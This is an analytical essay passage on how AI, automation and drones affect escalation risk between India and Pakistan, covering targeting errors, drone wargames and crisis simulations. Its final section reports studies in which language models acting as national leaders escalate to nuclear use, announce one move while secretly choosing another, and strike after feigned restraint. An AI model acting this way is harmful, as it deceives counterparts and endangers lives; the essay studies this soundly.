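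Some headlines sounded more certain than the general did. He said "must have", which sounds as if he was inferring a hit from where the munition ran out of fuel, not reporting confirmed damage. The munition could also have hit the hill without hitting a nuclear installation. India has an interest in calling the strike an accident, because the two countries agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

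This weapon was more automated than those in the other two accidents because it searched for targets by itself. But it did not need AI to home in on a radar beam, and Chauhan's account does not involve a misidentified target. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) explains that these munitions can stay airborne for a long time and come down if their search fails. If Chauhan is right, the mistake was to send such a weapon to search near a sensitive site without making sure it would come down somewhere harmless.

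It is uncertain why Pakistan did not escalate. Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026) says Pakistan stayed quiet about the site for more than a year while India distanced itself from it. The munition may have done no real damage, or Pakistan may not have wanted to draw attention to the hills. Its public silence does not show what its commanders thought that night. The small warhead might have been harder to ignore if it had hit a guarded tunnel entrance instead of bare rock.

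### The school in Minab

AI had a larger role in the worst of these mistakes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

Bloomberg later described an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays four contributing causes from the review: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Its headline mentions only AI. Kalinin (2026), writing about the same findings in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, identifies the AI system as Maven.

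The original error was in the records. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not properly updated its file. Sgourdou (2026), in HuffPost Greece, cites a CNN report that American personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database. A planner using paper records could have made the same mistake, but the software probably allowed the military to act quickly on the old entry and a great many others.

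Lack of time is only part of the explanation. If the school was on the target list that Central Command had kept for years, planners had plenty of time to check it before the war. But few people can look closely at a thousand files in the last days before an attack, especially after staff cuts.

The Minab strike is weak evidence on whether such a mistake leads to escalation, because the war had already begun. The United States and Israel were attacking targets across Iran that day, so one more strike could hardly change Iran's view of their intentions. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. India's strikes of 7 May 2025, by contrast, were meant to show restraint. If one of the nine sites had turned out to be a school full of children, Pakistan's leaders would have found it much harder to believe that India was limiting its attack, or to wait a day before responding.

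### Missiles that could carry either warhead

Pakistan would find it even harder to judge India's intentions if it did not know whether an incoming missile was nuclear-armed. A dual-capable missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and radar cannot show which one it is carrying. Software might identify the type of missile within seconds, but it could not identify the warhead.

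Arab News' *Pakistan says India’s use of nuclear-capable missiles boosts risk in future conflict* (2025) notes that India classifies the BrahMos as a conventional weapon and has not declared that it can carry a nuclear warhead. CISS argues that the missile could carry one, because its payload of 200 to 300 kilograms is enough for a type of compact warhead that CISS says India has tested. This shows that a nuclear version is technically possible, not that India has built one. Still, a Pakistani commander who is unsure whether a BrahMos is nuclear-armed may plan as if it is.

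Pakistan creates the same problem for India. Its Babur cruise missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and it has tested a submarine-launched version with a range of about 450 kilometres. In ThePrint's *Why compressed nuclear decision times should worry both India and Pakistan* (2026), the Indian researcher Anubhav Shankar Goswami expects Pakistan to put this missile on submarines that also fight conventional battles. The Indian navy would then have to treat each of these submarines as a possible nuclear threat. If it sank one to protect its ships, Pakistan might think that India was trying to destroy its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

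The short warning times result from missile speed and distance, not from AI. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* gives the BrahMos a flight time of two to five minutes and Pakistan's slower cruise missiles ten to fifteen. Goswami points out that Europeans faced a similar danger in the Cold War, when the United States stationed Pershing nuclear missiles in West Germany, and that a US Army study was already examining nuclear attacks at short notice in 1979. AI could make missile strikes more frequent or better aimed, but it would not shorten the missiles' flight times.

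### Where the 30-second claim came from

On 5 June 2025 Bilawal Bhutto-Zardari, a former foreign minister who led a Pakistani delegation to the United States after the conflict, told Bloomberg that Pakistan would have "about 30 seconds" to decide, from "a grainy little image", whether a missile carried a nuclear weapon. Geo News' *Indian actions boost nuclear risk in future conflict with Pakistan, warns Bilawal* shows that he was talking about future clashes. His remark seems to be the earliest version of a claim that writers on the region often make about the conflict itself, that Pakistan had only about 30 seconds to decide whether an incoming BrahMos was nuclear.

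The claim then changed:

| When | Speaker | Time to decide | What he was describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | Bhutto-Zardari, to Bloomberg | About 30 seconds | A future conflict |
| Later in June 2025 | Bhutto-Zardari, to The Sunday Times | "Only a few seconds" | The last day of the May fighting |
| Early July 2025 | Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, to Geo News | 30 to 45 seconds | The attack on Nur Khan air base |

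Dawn carried the second version, and NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) carried the third. Neither Bhutto-Zardari nor Sanaullah is reported to have given a source such as a radar log. Both had political reasons to stress the danger. Bhutto-Zardari was asking foreign governments to press India for talks, and Sanaullah was praising President Trump's part in ending the conflict, according to Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond*. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* sensibly treats the figure as a reported perception rather than a fact.

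A 30-second window to respond is physically plausible if a missile takes two minutes to arrive and operators need 90 seconds to detect and identify it. That combines the shortest flight with the slowest identification. With a five-minute flight, operators would have at least three and a half minutes.

It is less clear that anyone had to make a nuclear decision in that time. An air-defence crew has to decide before impact whether to shoot, but a government can wait to see what the missile does if it expects to be able to retaliate afterwards. One BrahMos could not destroy an arsenal spread around Pakistan. Waiting would feel much riskier if the missile seemed to be heading for the people who command that arsenal, and Nur Khan is close to the headquarters that manages it. The 30 seconds are most dangerous for a government that believes it must launch before the missile lands, and Pakistan has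 not said this is its policy.

### Using software to catch mistakes

Militaries shot down the wrong aircraft long before they used AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

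In two accidents in 2003, by contrast, the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths, according to Horowitz and Kahn. The operators routinely relied on the automated settings. Neither people nor machines are reliably better under pressure, so the best arrangement probably lets each catch the other's mistakes.

Faster software could leave more time for checking. A program that compares new satellite images with old files might have detected that the site in Minab had changed, and one that tracks friendly flights might have warned the crew near Srinagar. US Central Command seems to agree. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that after Minab the command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

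A second program helps only if it has different information from the first. If it catches 80 per cent of the errors in a list that is 94 per cent accurate, the chance of a mistake among nine targets falls to about 10 per cent, the same as with careful officers. If both programs use the same outdated file, the second will miss the first's errors and the chance stays at 43 per cent. The officer may be even more confident because two systems gave the same answer.

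South Asian Voices recommends that India and Pakistan regularly check old targeting data, and get confirmation from several sources before striking anything civilian or dual-capable. In APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, the analyst Sahar Khan proposes "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences. Crews would need a second confirmation before engaging new kinds of target during an unclear alert, when a false signal or misread radar track could mislead them.

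Such a pause is dangerous for a crew that may have two minutes to stop a real missile. It is much less dangerous for a staff choosing which building to bomb, because the building will still be there in an hour.

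## Whether precise and uncrewed strikes make restraint easier

Careful checking can prevent strikes on the wrong building, but even an accurate strike can start a war. Optimists argue that precise, uncrewed weapons are less provocative. A government that can destroy a single house from a distance, without risking a pilot, can punish its rival without resorting to an air raid, and the rival may find the smaller attack easier to leave unanswered.

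People who argue that precise and uncrewed strikes make restraint easier often treat three technologies as one. Precision means that a weapon lands close to where it was aimed, remote control keeps the crew out of the vehicle, and AI helps to find or choose the target. A weapon can have one of these without the others. Indian pilots launched accurate cruise missiles on 7 May 2025, for instance, while many of the drones that Pakistan reportedly sent the next night were crude decoys. The best experiments on restraint test only the effect of remote control.

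### The case for restraint

Precise weapons should kill fewer bystanders. A bomb that misses a militant's house by 50 metres may destroy neighbours' homes that a direct hit might have spared. Fewer civilian deaths should reduce public anger and the pressure on the other government to retaliate.

Uncrewed aircraft do not put the attacker's pilots at risk. If Pakistan had shot down an Indian drone in February 2019, there would have been wreckage but no captured pilot. India could also have denied losing the drone, which is hard once a prisoner has appeared on television.

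Erik Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), describes several incidents that fit the argument. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposed sanctions. In May 2017 Iran threatened to strike Pakistani territory after militants based there attacked Iranian security forces. When Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone in Pakistani airspace the next month, Iran made no public comment.

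These comparisons are suggestive, but the incidents differed in other ways. The jet was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, which could have angered Russia whether or not anyone was on board. Iran's threat followed a militant attack, not the loss of an aircraft.

MIT political scientist Lin-Greenberg argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Drones give leaders another option when doing nothing looks weak and sending jets looks reckless.

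### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran what he calls comparative wargames, in which several teams work through the same crisis at the same time, with one detail that differs between teams. *Wargame of Drones* (2022) reports seven such games with 28 players, all of whom had military experience and half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations. *Game of Drones* (2019) states that the games took place at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017.

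He randomly assigned players to teams of three to five and to one of two versions of the scenario. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. The scenario resembled a proxy conflict. Dakastan, a fictional American ally, had a border dispute with neighbouring Katunia and was under attack by armed groups that Katunia backed. A Katunian missile then brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia.

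Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the crash site | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
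| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one group agreed. The teams that lost a crew were angrier, but they still limited their strikes. One chose a single missile site and planned to hit it from friendly airspace. Another chose aircraft hangars, to reduce the risk of killing anyone. The third would attack only forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

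Seven teams are too few for much statistical analysis, but such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group one time in 35.

The games measured only the first response, and nobody played Katunia, so they can't show how the crisis would have ended. One of the drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could weaken restraint, perhaps sooner in a country with few drones.

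### When the pilot survives

The two versions of the story differed in the number of deaths as well as in whether the aircraft had a crew. A follow-up survey of 158 American military officers separated these two factors. It described a similar shootdown, in which the aircraft was either a drone or a plane whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. The officers chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force or a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone, even compared with cases in which the pilot survived.

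Lin-Greenberg's dissertation gives a full breakdown of answers from 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public. The public column below combines answers about militarily weak and strong rivals.

| What the rival shot down | Officers choosing a show of force or air strike | Officers choosing an air strike | Public choosing a show of force or air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% |
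| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% |
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% |

The public reacted about as strongly to a captured pilot as to a dead one, which fits the pressure on India's government in 2019. Among officers, the pilot's death made by far the largest difference to support for an air strike. Six of the 19 officers in the rescue group chose a strike, compared with four of the 19 in the drone group, a difference that could easily be chance. Using uncrewed aircraft may therefore prevent strikes mainly because no pilot can die.

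### More crises, each of them milder

Drones could also make crises more common. *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg's book, argues that they make conflict more frequent while making any one clash less likely to grow. The first effect is a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes the book's summary of the two effects, "more but milder conflicts".

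Wargames and surveys suggest that governments may send drones more readily than crewed aircraft, and that their rivals may shoot at drones more readily. When Lin-Greenberg's teams chose an aircraft for a reconnaissance flight near Katunia, only one team wanted to send the crewed plane, and it sent a drone as well. In another experiment, he asked 78 officers how far they would go against an armed aircraft approaching a coalition base. If it was an Iranian-made drone, 51 per cent were willing to shoot it down, compared with 10 per cent if it was a crewed jet. Members of the public, however, preferred a crewed mission that would succeed to a drone mission that would probably fail.

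Whether the world becomes safer depends on both effects. Alnajar, who reviewed the book for the Journal of Peace Research, complains that it never works out their combined effect. He also points out that the book concedes that drones narrow the range of peaceful settlements, which agrees with Fearon's result about wars with smaller losses.

Suppose that without drones India and Pakistan would have two crises in ten years, each with a 3 per cent chance of becoming a major war, and that drones would cut the chance for each crisis to 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and the example treats the crises as independent.

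| | Crises in ten years | Risk in each crisis | Chance of at least one major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drones | 2 | 3% | 5.9% |
| Drones, twice as many crises | 4 | 1% | 3.9% |
| Drones, five times as many crises | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |

A decade with ten crises is more dangerous than a decade with two, although each crisis is only a third as risky. The total risk would be equal at about six crises. Ten crises that kill 60 people each in limited fighting also cause more deaths than two that kill 200 each.

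Real crises are unlikely to be independent of one another. Leaders may get better at managing them, or each crisis may set the minimum level of force for the next, as seems to have happened between 2016 and 2025.

In South Asia, a militant attack usually starts the crisis, so making force easier to use would raise the number of crises mainly by encouraging India to retaliate for attacks it once would have left unanswered. Precision could have the same effect if, as some people in Delhi believe, the risk to bystanders helped dissuade India from retaliating militarily after the 2008 Mumbai attack.

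Attitudes may be changing. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) reports that both sides appear to believe they can sustain limited operations without a full-scale war. It adds that whoever strikes first will probably gain the decisive advantage, a belief that would make the next crisis more severe. Ali (2025) quotes an adviser at the United States Institute of Peace who thinks rounds of drone and missile attacks could become routine, like artillery fire in Kashmir. This may already be happening at the lowest level, since the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare* describes constant drone use along the Line of Control.

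But India did not strike after the Delhi car explosion of November 2025, which counts a little against the moral hazard.

### Drones in May 2025

The four-day conflict was a rough test of whether drones limit escalation. It began with missiles, turned to drones for two nights and ended with missiles again.

On a hopeful reading, drones took the place of more dangerous strikes. The Diplomat's *Crisis Without Closure* (2025) suggests that India could use loitering munitions to send a message without inviting the escalation that an ordinary air strike would. Joshua White, in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025), observes that neither military seems to have reacted to the drones with extreme alarm. He places them in a "murky middle ground" between artillery fire, which both sides are used to, and missiles. Neither country is known to have retaliated specifically for the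 drones it lost, which is what Lin-Greenberg would expect.

It's less clear what the two sides would have done without drones. Neither air force was willing to fly crewed aircraft into the other's defences that week, so they probably would not have launched ordinary air raids instead. They might have fired more missiles or attacked less.

The drone strikes may instead have been a step towards the missile strikes. At the time, *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* (Dawn, 2025) called the Indian drone strikes the start of "a new and dangerous phase". India said it struck the air bases because of Pakistan's drone attacks.

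Lin-Greenberg's shootdown experiments do not cover this situation, because his players had lost a drone, whereas Indian leaders on 9 May were facing hundreds of them. A government under attack worries about what the drones might hit, and it has little reason to hold back just because the enemy's pilots are safe.

Drones can also prepare the way for a larger missile strike instead of replacing it. In his Stimson Center paper, Clary suggests that India's earlier drone attacks may have weakened Pakistan's air defences, partly through direct damage and partly because crews who fear a radar-hunting weapon keep their radars switched off. On the last night, India reportedly sent decoys and radar-hunting drones along with its missiles. Basrur (2025) writes in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities* that loitering munitions also supported the missile strikes of 7 May. White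 adds that a military may take the loss of its radars as a sign that a deeper attack is coming, even if the attacker plans nothing more.

It is unclear when India decided to hit the air bases. If ministers had decided by 8 May, that day's strikes on radars were probably preparation. India's account implies that they decided later, after more drone raids, but a government has good reason to present a large attack as a reply. On the published record, drones may have held the fighting at a lower level for about two nights, but it then escalated, and the drones probably made the last night's strikes easier to carry out.

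### American officers and South Asian leaders

Lin-Greenberg's players were American military personnel dealing with a loss in someone else's border dispute. Indian and Pakistani leaders must answer to voters, rivals and generals for attacks on their own cities. Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating the games with civilian officials and players from other countries.

Public pressure could make South Asian leaders less restrained than his teams. Before the 2019 air strike at Balakot, Modi had criticised his predecessor as weak on terrorism and was running for re-election. White argues that Indians now expect retaliation before any inquiry into who was responsible. A government under that pressure might feel obliged to retaliate even for the loss of a drone if television channels had shown the wreckage all evening.

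Iran's downing of an American drone in June 2019 is evidence on the other side. The drone was worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. Trump, an elected politician with a large audience, reasoned much as the officers did.

India's behaviour on 7 May 2025 also differed from the wargames, but towards restraint. It did not strike back for its lost jets that day, whereas all three American teams that lost a crew chose to strike. India's pilots were reportedly safe, so no death or capture added to the pressure to retaliate. This fits the survey result that a pilot's death matters more to officers than whether the aircraft had a pilot. But when Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 in February 2018, Israel destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, according to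 Alnajar, even though the pilot survived.

### Accuracy and AI

There is less evidence that accuracy restrained anyone in May 2025. India's opening strikes were precise, but Pakistan still reported civilian deaths and fought back the same night. Attackers can use precise weapons to spare bystanders only if they know who is in the building.

White sees two further problems. India has now hit Muridke and Bahawalpur, the best-known militant sites on its list, so after another massacre it may look for equally significant targets and choose Pakistani intelligence or military facilities, however accurate its missiles are. India also showed that it could hit defended air bases, including one near Pakistan's army headquarters. Missiles accurate enough to spare a militant's neighbours also put command posts at risk, and White thinks India's strikes on the bases could push Pakistan to mobilise earlier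 and escalate faster next time.

The wargames are even further from a test of AI. The Predator in them was unarmed and flown remotely by people. No player had to approve a target proposed by software or respond to a strike that software had helped plan. Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question. A government that loses an autonomous drone might react as mildly as his teams did, because it has still lost only a machine. But a government struck by one may wonder whether anyone ordered the attack.

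## Wargames on automation, AI and escalation

Nobody knows from experience how a nuclear-armed government would respond to an attack ordered by a machine. Researchers have tried to find out with wargames, in which people, or more recently language models, play rival governments in an invented crisis.

In a wargame, each team has to respond to what the other has just done, so a move that one team considers mild can alarm the other. Andrew Reddie, who designs wargames at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in slides for the disarmament school ISODARCO (2024) that surveys do not capture this interaction. He also lists unsolved design problems, such as how abstract to make a game, how many players it needs and whether experts play differently from non-experts.

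Many wargames are illustrative, meaning that one set of players goes through one crisis and the organisers report what happened. Such a game can reveal a danger nobody had thought of, but it can't show how likely the danger is or what caused it. If a crisis involving fast automated systems ends in missile fire, the same players might have fired missiles without those systems.

A randomised game, like Lin-Greenberg's about the lost aircraft, randomly assigns players to two versions that differ in one detail. Any difference between the groups then comes from that detail or from chance. Chance matters a great deal when there are few players, and the sample size can be hard to define. If ten people in one room make three decisions each, the sample could be thirty decisions, ten players or one game. Thirty overstates the sample size because the players have been listening to one another.

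Players also know that nobody will die, although some still get visibly stressed. A crisis that would take weeks has to fit into a day or two, so players are short of time regardless of what the software does.

### RAND's fast machines

RAND, an American research organisation, described an illustrative game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It set China against the United States and Japan in a future where all of them have large numbers of autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, summarised the moves later that year:

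1. China announces that it will impose its will on the region. The United States hacks a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier is old-fashioned enough for this to make little difference.
2. The United States and Japan hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to work without human approval. China just watches.
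3. China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point of it, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine warfare and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sink a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths of the game.
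6. China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which take casualties and withdraw. China declares victory.

The game stopped there. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

RAND concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but this sequence shows little sign of that. The blockade confused the Americans because it was odd, not because it came too quickly. China could sink a cargo ship and shoot down aircraft without killing anyone, which probably made both attacks look safe, but the response killed a submarine crew. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation blames the machines' unclear reasoning and the low psychological barrier to attacking something uncrewed. RAND also lists causes other than speed, including differences between machine and human reasoning and limited experience with such weapons.

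RAND also argues that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can stop to think and losing machines is less serious than losing people. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people's lives are at risk. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. However, the safer arrangement left the Americans and Japanese reacting to whatever China did, and a military that expects to lose the initiative in this way may not keep that arrangement.

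India says that people decide whether to strike, but its software would help find guns, missile units and air bases that have people in them, so India fits neither description.

The game was run once, with no comparison run using slower weapons, and RAND calls the report exploratory. The game shows one way that autonomous weapons could draw two sides into a fight neither had planned, but not that slower weapons would have kept them out of it.

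### What the CSIS players knew about their rival

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised game from 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, ran a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them briefings that differed on only one point. One group knew how much AI the rival used and that the two sides were evenly matched, while the other knew that the rival had AI but not how the rival used it.

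CSIS had scripted the rival's moves, so it escalated whatever the players did:

- **Round one** was a crisis without fighting. Each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military moves.
- **Round two** began with cruise missile strikes on the ally's airfield and naval base. They killed up to 20 of the ally's personnel and four of the players' own military advisers.
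- **Round three** began with attacks on the players' satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, along with a threat to use nuclear weapons.

In round one, the two groups chose similar kinds of pressure at similar levels of severity, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds. The groups also gave similar estimates of nuclear risk in the later rounds. In round three, however, the players who didn't know how the rival used AI chose significantly harsher conventional strikes, which they called "escalating to de-escalate". The other group kept its strikes limited, hoping to leave the rival a way out.

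The CSIS game can't show whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous, because both groups of players faced a rival with AI. It therefore doesn't support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. CSIS recommends that future games add a group facing a rival without AI.

The sample was also too small to rule out a real difference in round one. Suppose that 5 of 14 players (36 per cent) in one group and 10 of 15 (67 per cent) in the other had chosen a harsh response. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. The difference in round three, by contrast, could be a false positive. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent standard have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive.

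RAND's finding and the CSIS result are compatible because the two games tested different things. RAND's game included fast machines but had no version without them for comparison. CSIS kept the pace the same for both groups and varied only what they knew about the rival. Even in RAND's game, automation had little effect in the early moves, and nothing happened when the American and Japanese ships switched their defences to automatic.

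Both games went wrong partly because one side could not understand the other's AI. The Americans in RAND's game could not understand a blockade that an AI had ordered, and the CSIS players attacked more forcefully when they knew less about the rival's AI. In Boyd's terms, the problem was orientation, and a slower pace would have helped only if the players had used the time to find out more.

The CSIS players who knew about the rival's AI also assumed that it could recognise restraint, and they spoke of signalling to the rival's algorithms as well as its leaders. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If RAND is right, the rival's AI might mislabel a carefully limited strike in the information it gives the rival's leaders.

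Some of the same players wanted to attack the systems that helped the rival's leaders make decisions, hoping to slow the crisis and prevent retaliation at machine speed. Others warned that a rival cut off from new information would get even worse advice from its software. Such an attack would be especially dangerous in South Asia, because Pakistani leaders who lost their command systems in an Indian strike would be unlikely to see the strike as an attempt to slow the crisis.

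### Indians and Pakistanis in Bahrain

In February 2026 the British institute BASIC ran two crisis simulations in Bahrain with Indian and Pakistani participants. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) describes two invented nuclear powers, Yellow and Purple, that closely resemble India and Pakistan.

The scenario begins on 27 August 2028 with an explosion in a crowded part of Yellow's capital. Yellow's intelligence service suspects that Purple sponsored it but isn't sure, while Purple's intelligence service finds no sign of state involvement. Two weeks later, Yellow bombs what it calls a terrorist training compound in Purple. BASIC wrote all of these events in advance, including the air strike, and some participants objected to starting from that point.

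From then on the teams made their own choices. Each had a leader, ministers, diplomats and an officer with a hotline to the other side, and could take six actions in each of four rounds. BASIC's staff decided how each action turned out. They did not allow accidents or let outside powers step in to stop the fighting. Participants played their own side in the first simulation and swapped in the second, with Pakistanis running Yellow and Indians running Purple.

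| Round | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow phones to say it meant no harm to Purple's state; Purple says it will restore its sovereignty "come what may" | Purple hits a military base; Yellow hits an air base that houses nuclear-capable aircraft |
| 2 | Purple strikes army bases and command centres and mobilises | Purple hits several bases and orders tactical nuclear weapons forward; Yellow hits five military sites |
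| 3 | Yellow strikes a base, launches cyberattacks and moves its carrier group | Each side hits the other's oil refineries; Purple fires a non-nuclear electromagnetic-pulse weapon at a Yellow city |
| 4 | Purple ignores the hotline and attacks Yellow's command and surveillance systems; no ceasefire | The two sides agree on a ceasefire |

In both simulations, each side saw its own attacks as measured replies and the other's as escalation. In the first, Purple's team took care to avoid places where nuclear and conventional forces were located together, but Yellow's leader still complained, "we want to de-escalate, but they want to escalate."

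The strongest evidence about decision time comes from the attack on the air base in the second simulation. Yellow's team chose the target hastily as the first round was ending, and Wheeler and colleagues found that the team had not consciously decided to cross a nuclear line. Purple's defence minister nevertheless called the attack "a counterforce strike", meaning one aimed at Purple's nuclear weapons. The escalation was inadvertent, and haste seems to have contributed to it.

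Haste may not have been the main cause, though. One of Yellow's ministers had argued that this was a chance to establish dominance over Purple "once and for all", and the team might have picked the same base with another hour to discuss it. Purple's players in the first simulation had the same four-round format and still considered which targets to avoid. Any haste came from BASIC's timetable, not from software.

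The second simulation came closer to nuclear use than the first, but only the second ended in a ceasefire. Wheeler and colleagues think the players began to fear the crisis itself more than each other. Both teams had also done enough damage to claim a victory at home. Even then, Yellow's team suspected a trick, and one minister wanted "one more hit" before agreeing. That instinct was realistic enough, since India's former chief of defence staff has described striking last as a principle.

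The different endings are weak evidence because BASIC ran each version only once, and the first might have reached a ceasefire in a fifth round. In the second simulation, the two officers with the hotline spoke in every round while the fighting got worse, so BASIC's proposals cover what the two sides say to each other as well as new phone lines.

Swapping sides was meant to make the players more understanding, but it had the opposite effect. The Pakistanis who played Yellow had it set off car bombs and carry out targeted killings in Purple's cities, much like the attacks Pakistan accuses India of sponsoring. Wheeler and colleagues believe the participants acted out their worst assumptions about the other country. The second simulation is therefore better evidence of what Pakistanis and Indians expect from each other than of what either government would do.

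The main weakness of the two simulations as evidence for the argument about AI is that neither AI nor decision time differed between them. The players also began after Yellow's two-week political decision cycle, so the simulations can't show whether faster targeting would shorten it.

### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to play leaders in invented crises. In the early study that others build on, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models this way. According to the researchers' summary, published by the university institute Stanford HAI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some games ended in nuclear use. The worst was the only model not trained on human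 feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers to steer it away from harmful ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time.

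Every game included nuclear threats or alerts. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the game's random accidents escalated a choice that was already extreme. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none did.

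Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one deadline game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack based on that restraint.

Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking about each one, so this result doesn't show that time pressure causes escalation. A model that is losing on the last turn has no later turn in which waiting could help it. BASIC hid the end of its simulations from the players for this reason. The closest equivalent in a real war would be a rush to make one more strike before a ceasefire. The games with and without deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline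 from that of the storyline.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead of back-and-forth play to test many more situations. It has 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, with different countries as the decision-maker. Eight models answered each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Those recommending nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers.

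The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated, which an officer who asked only once could not detect. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model's recommendation was nuclear on some tries and non-nuclear on others.

The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 20 per cent when advising Pakistan. India's rate was among the lowest. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since Pakistan does threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But a Pakistani staff that consulted such a model would be advised to consider nuclear options more often than an Indian staff in the same position. Nobody put the questions to human experts, so it is unknown whether officials would be more or less cautious than the models.

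### How easily the answers change

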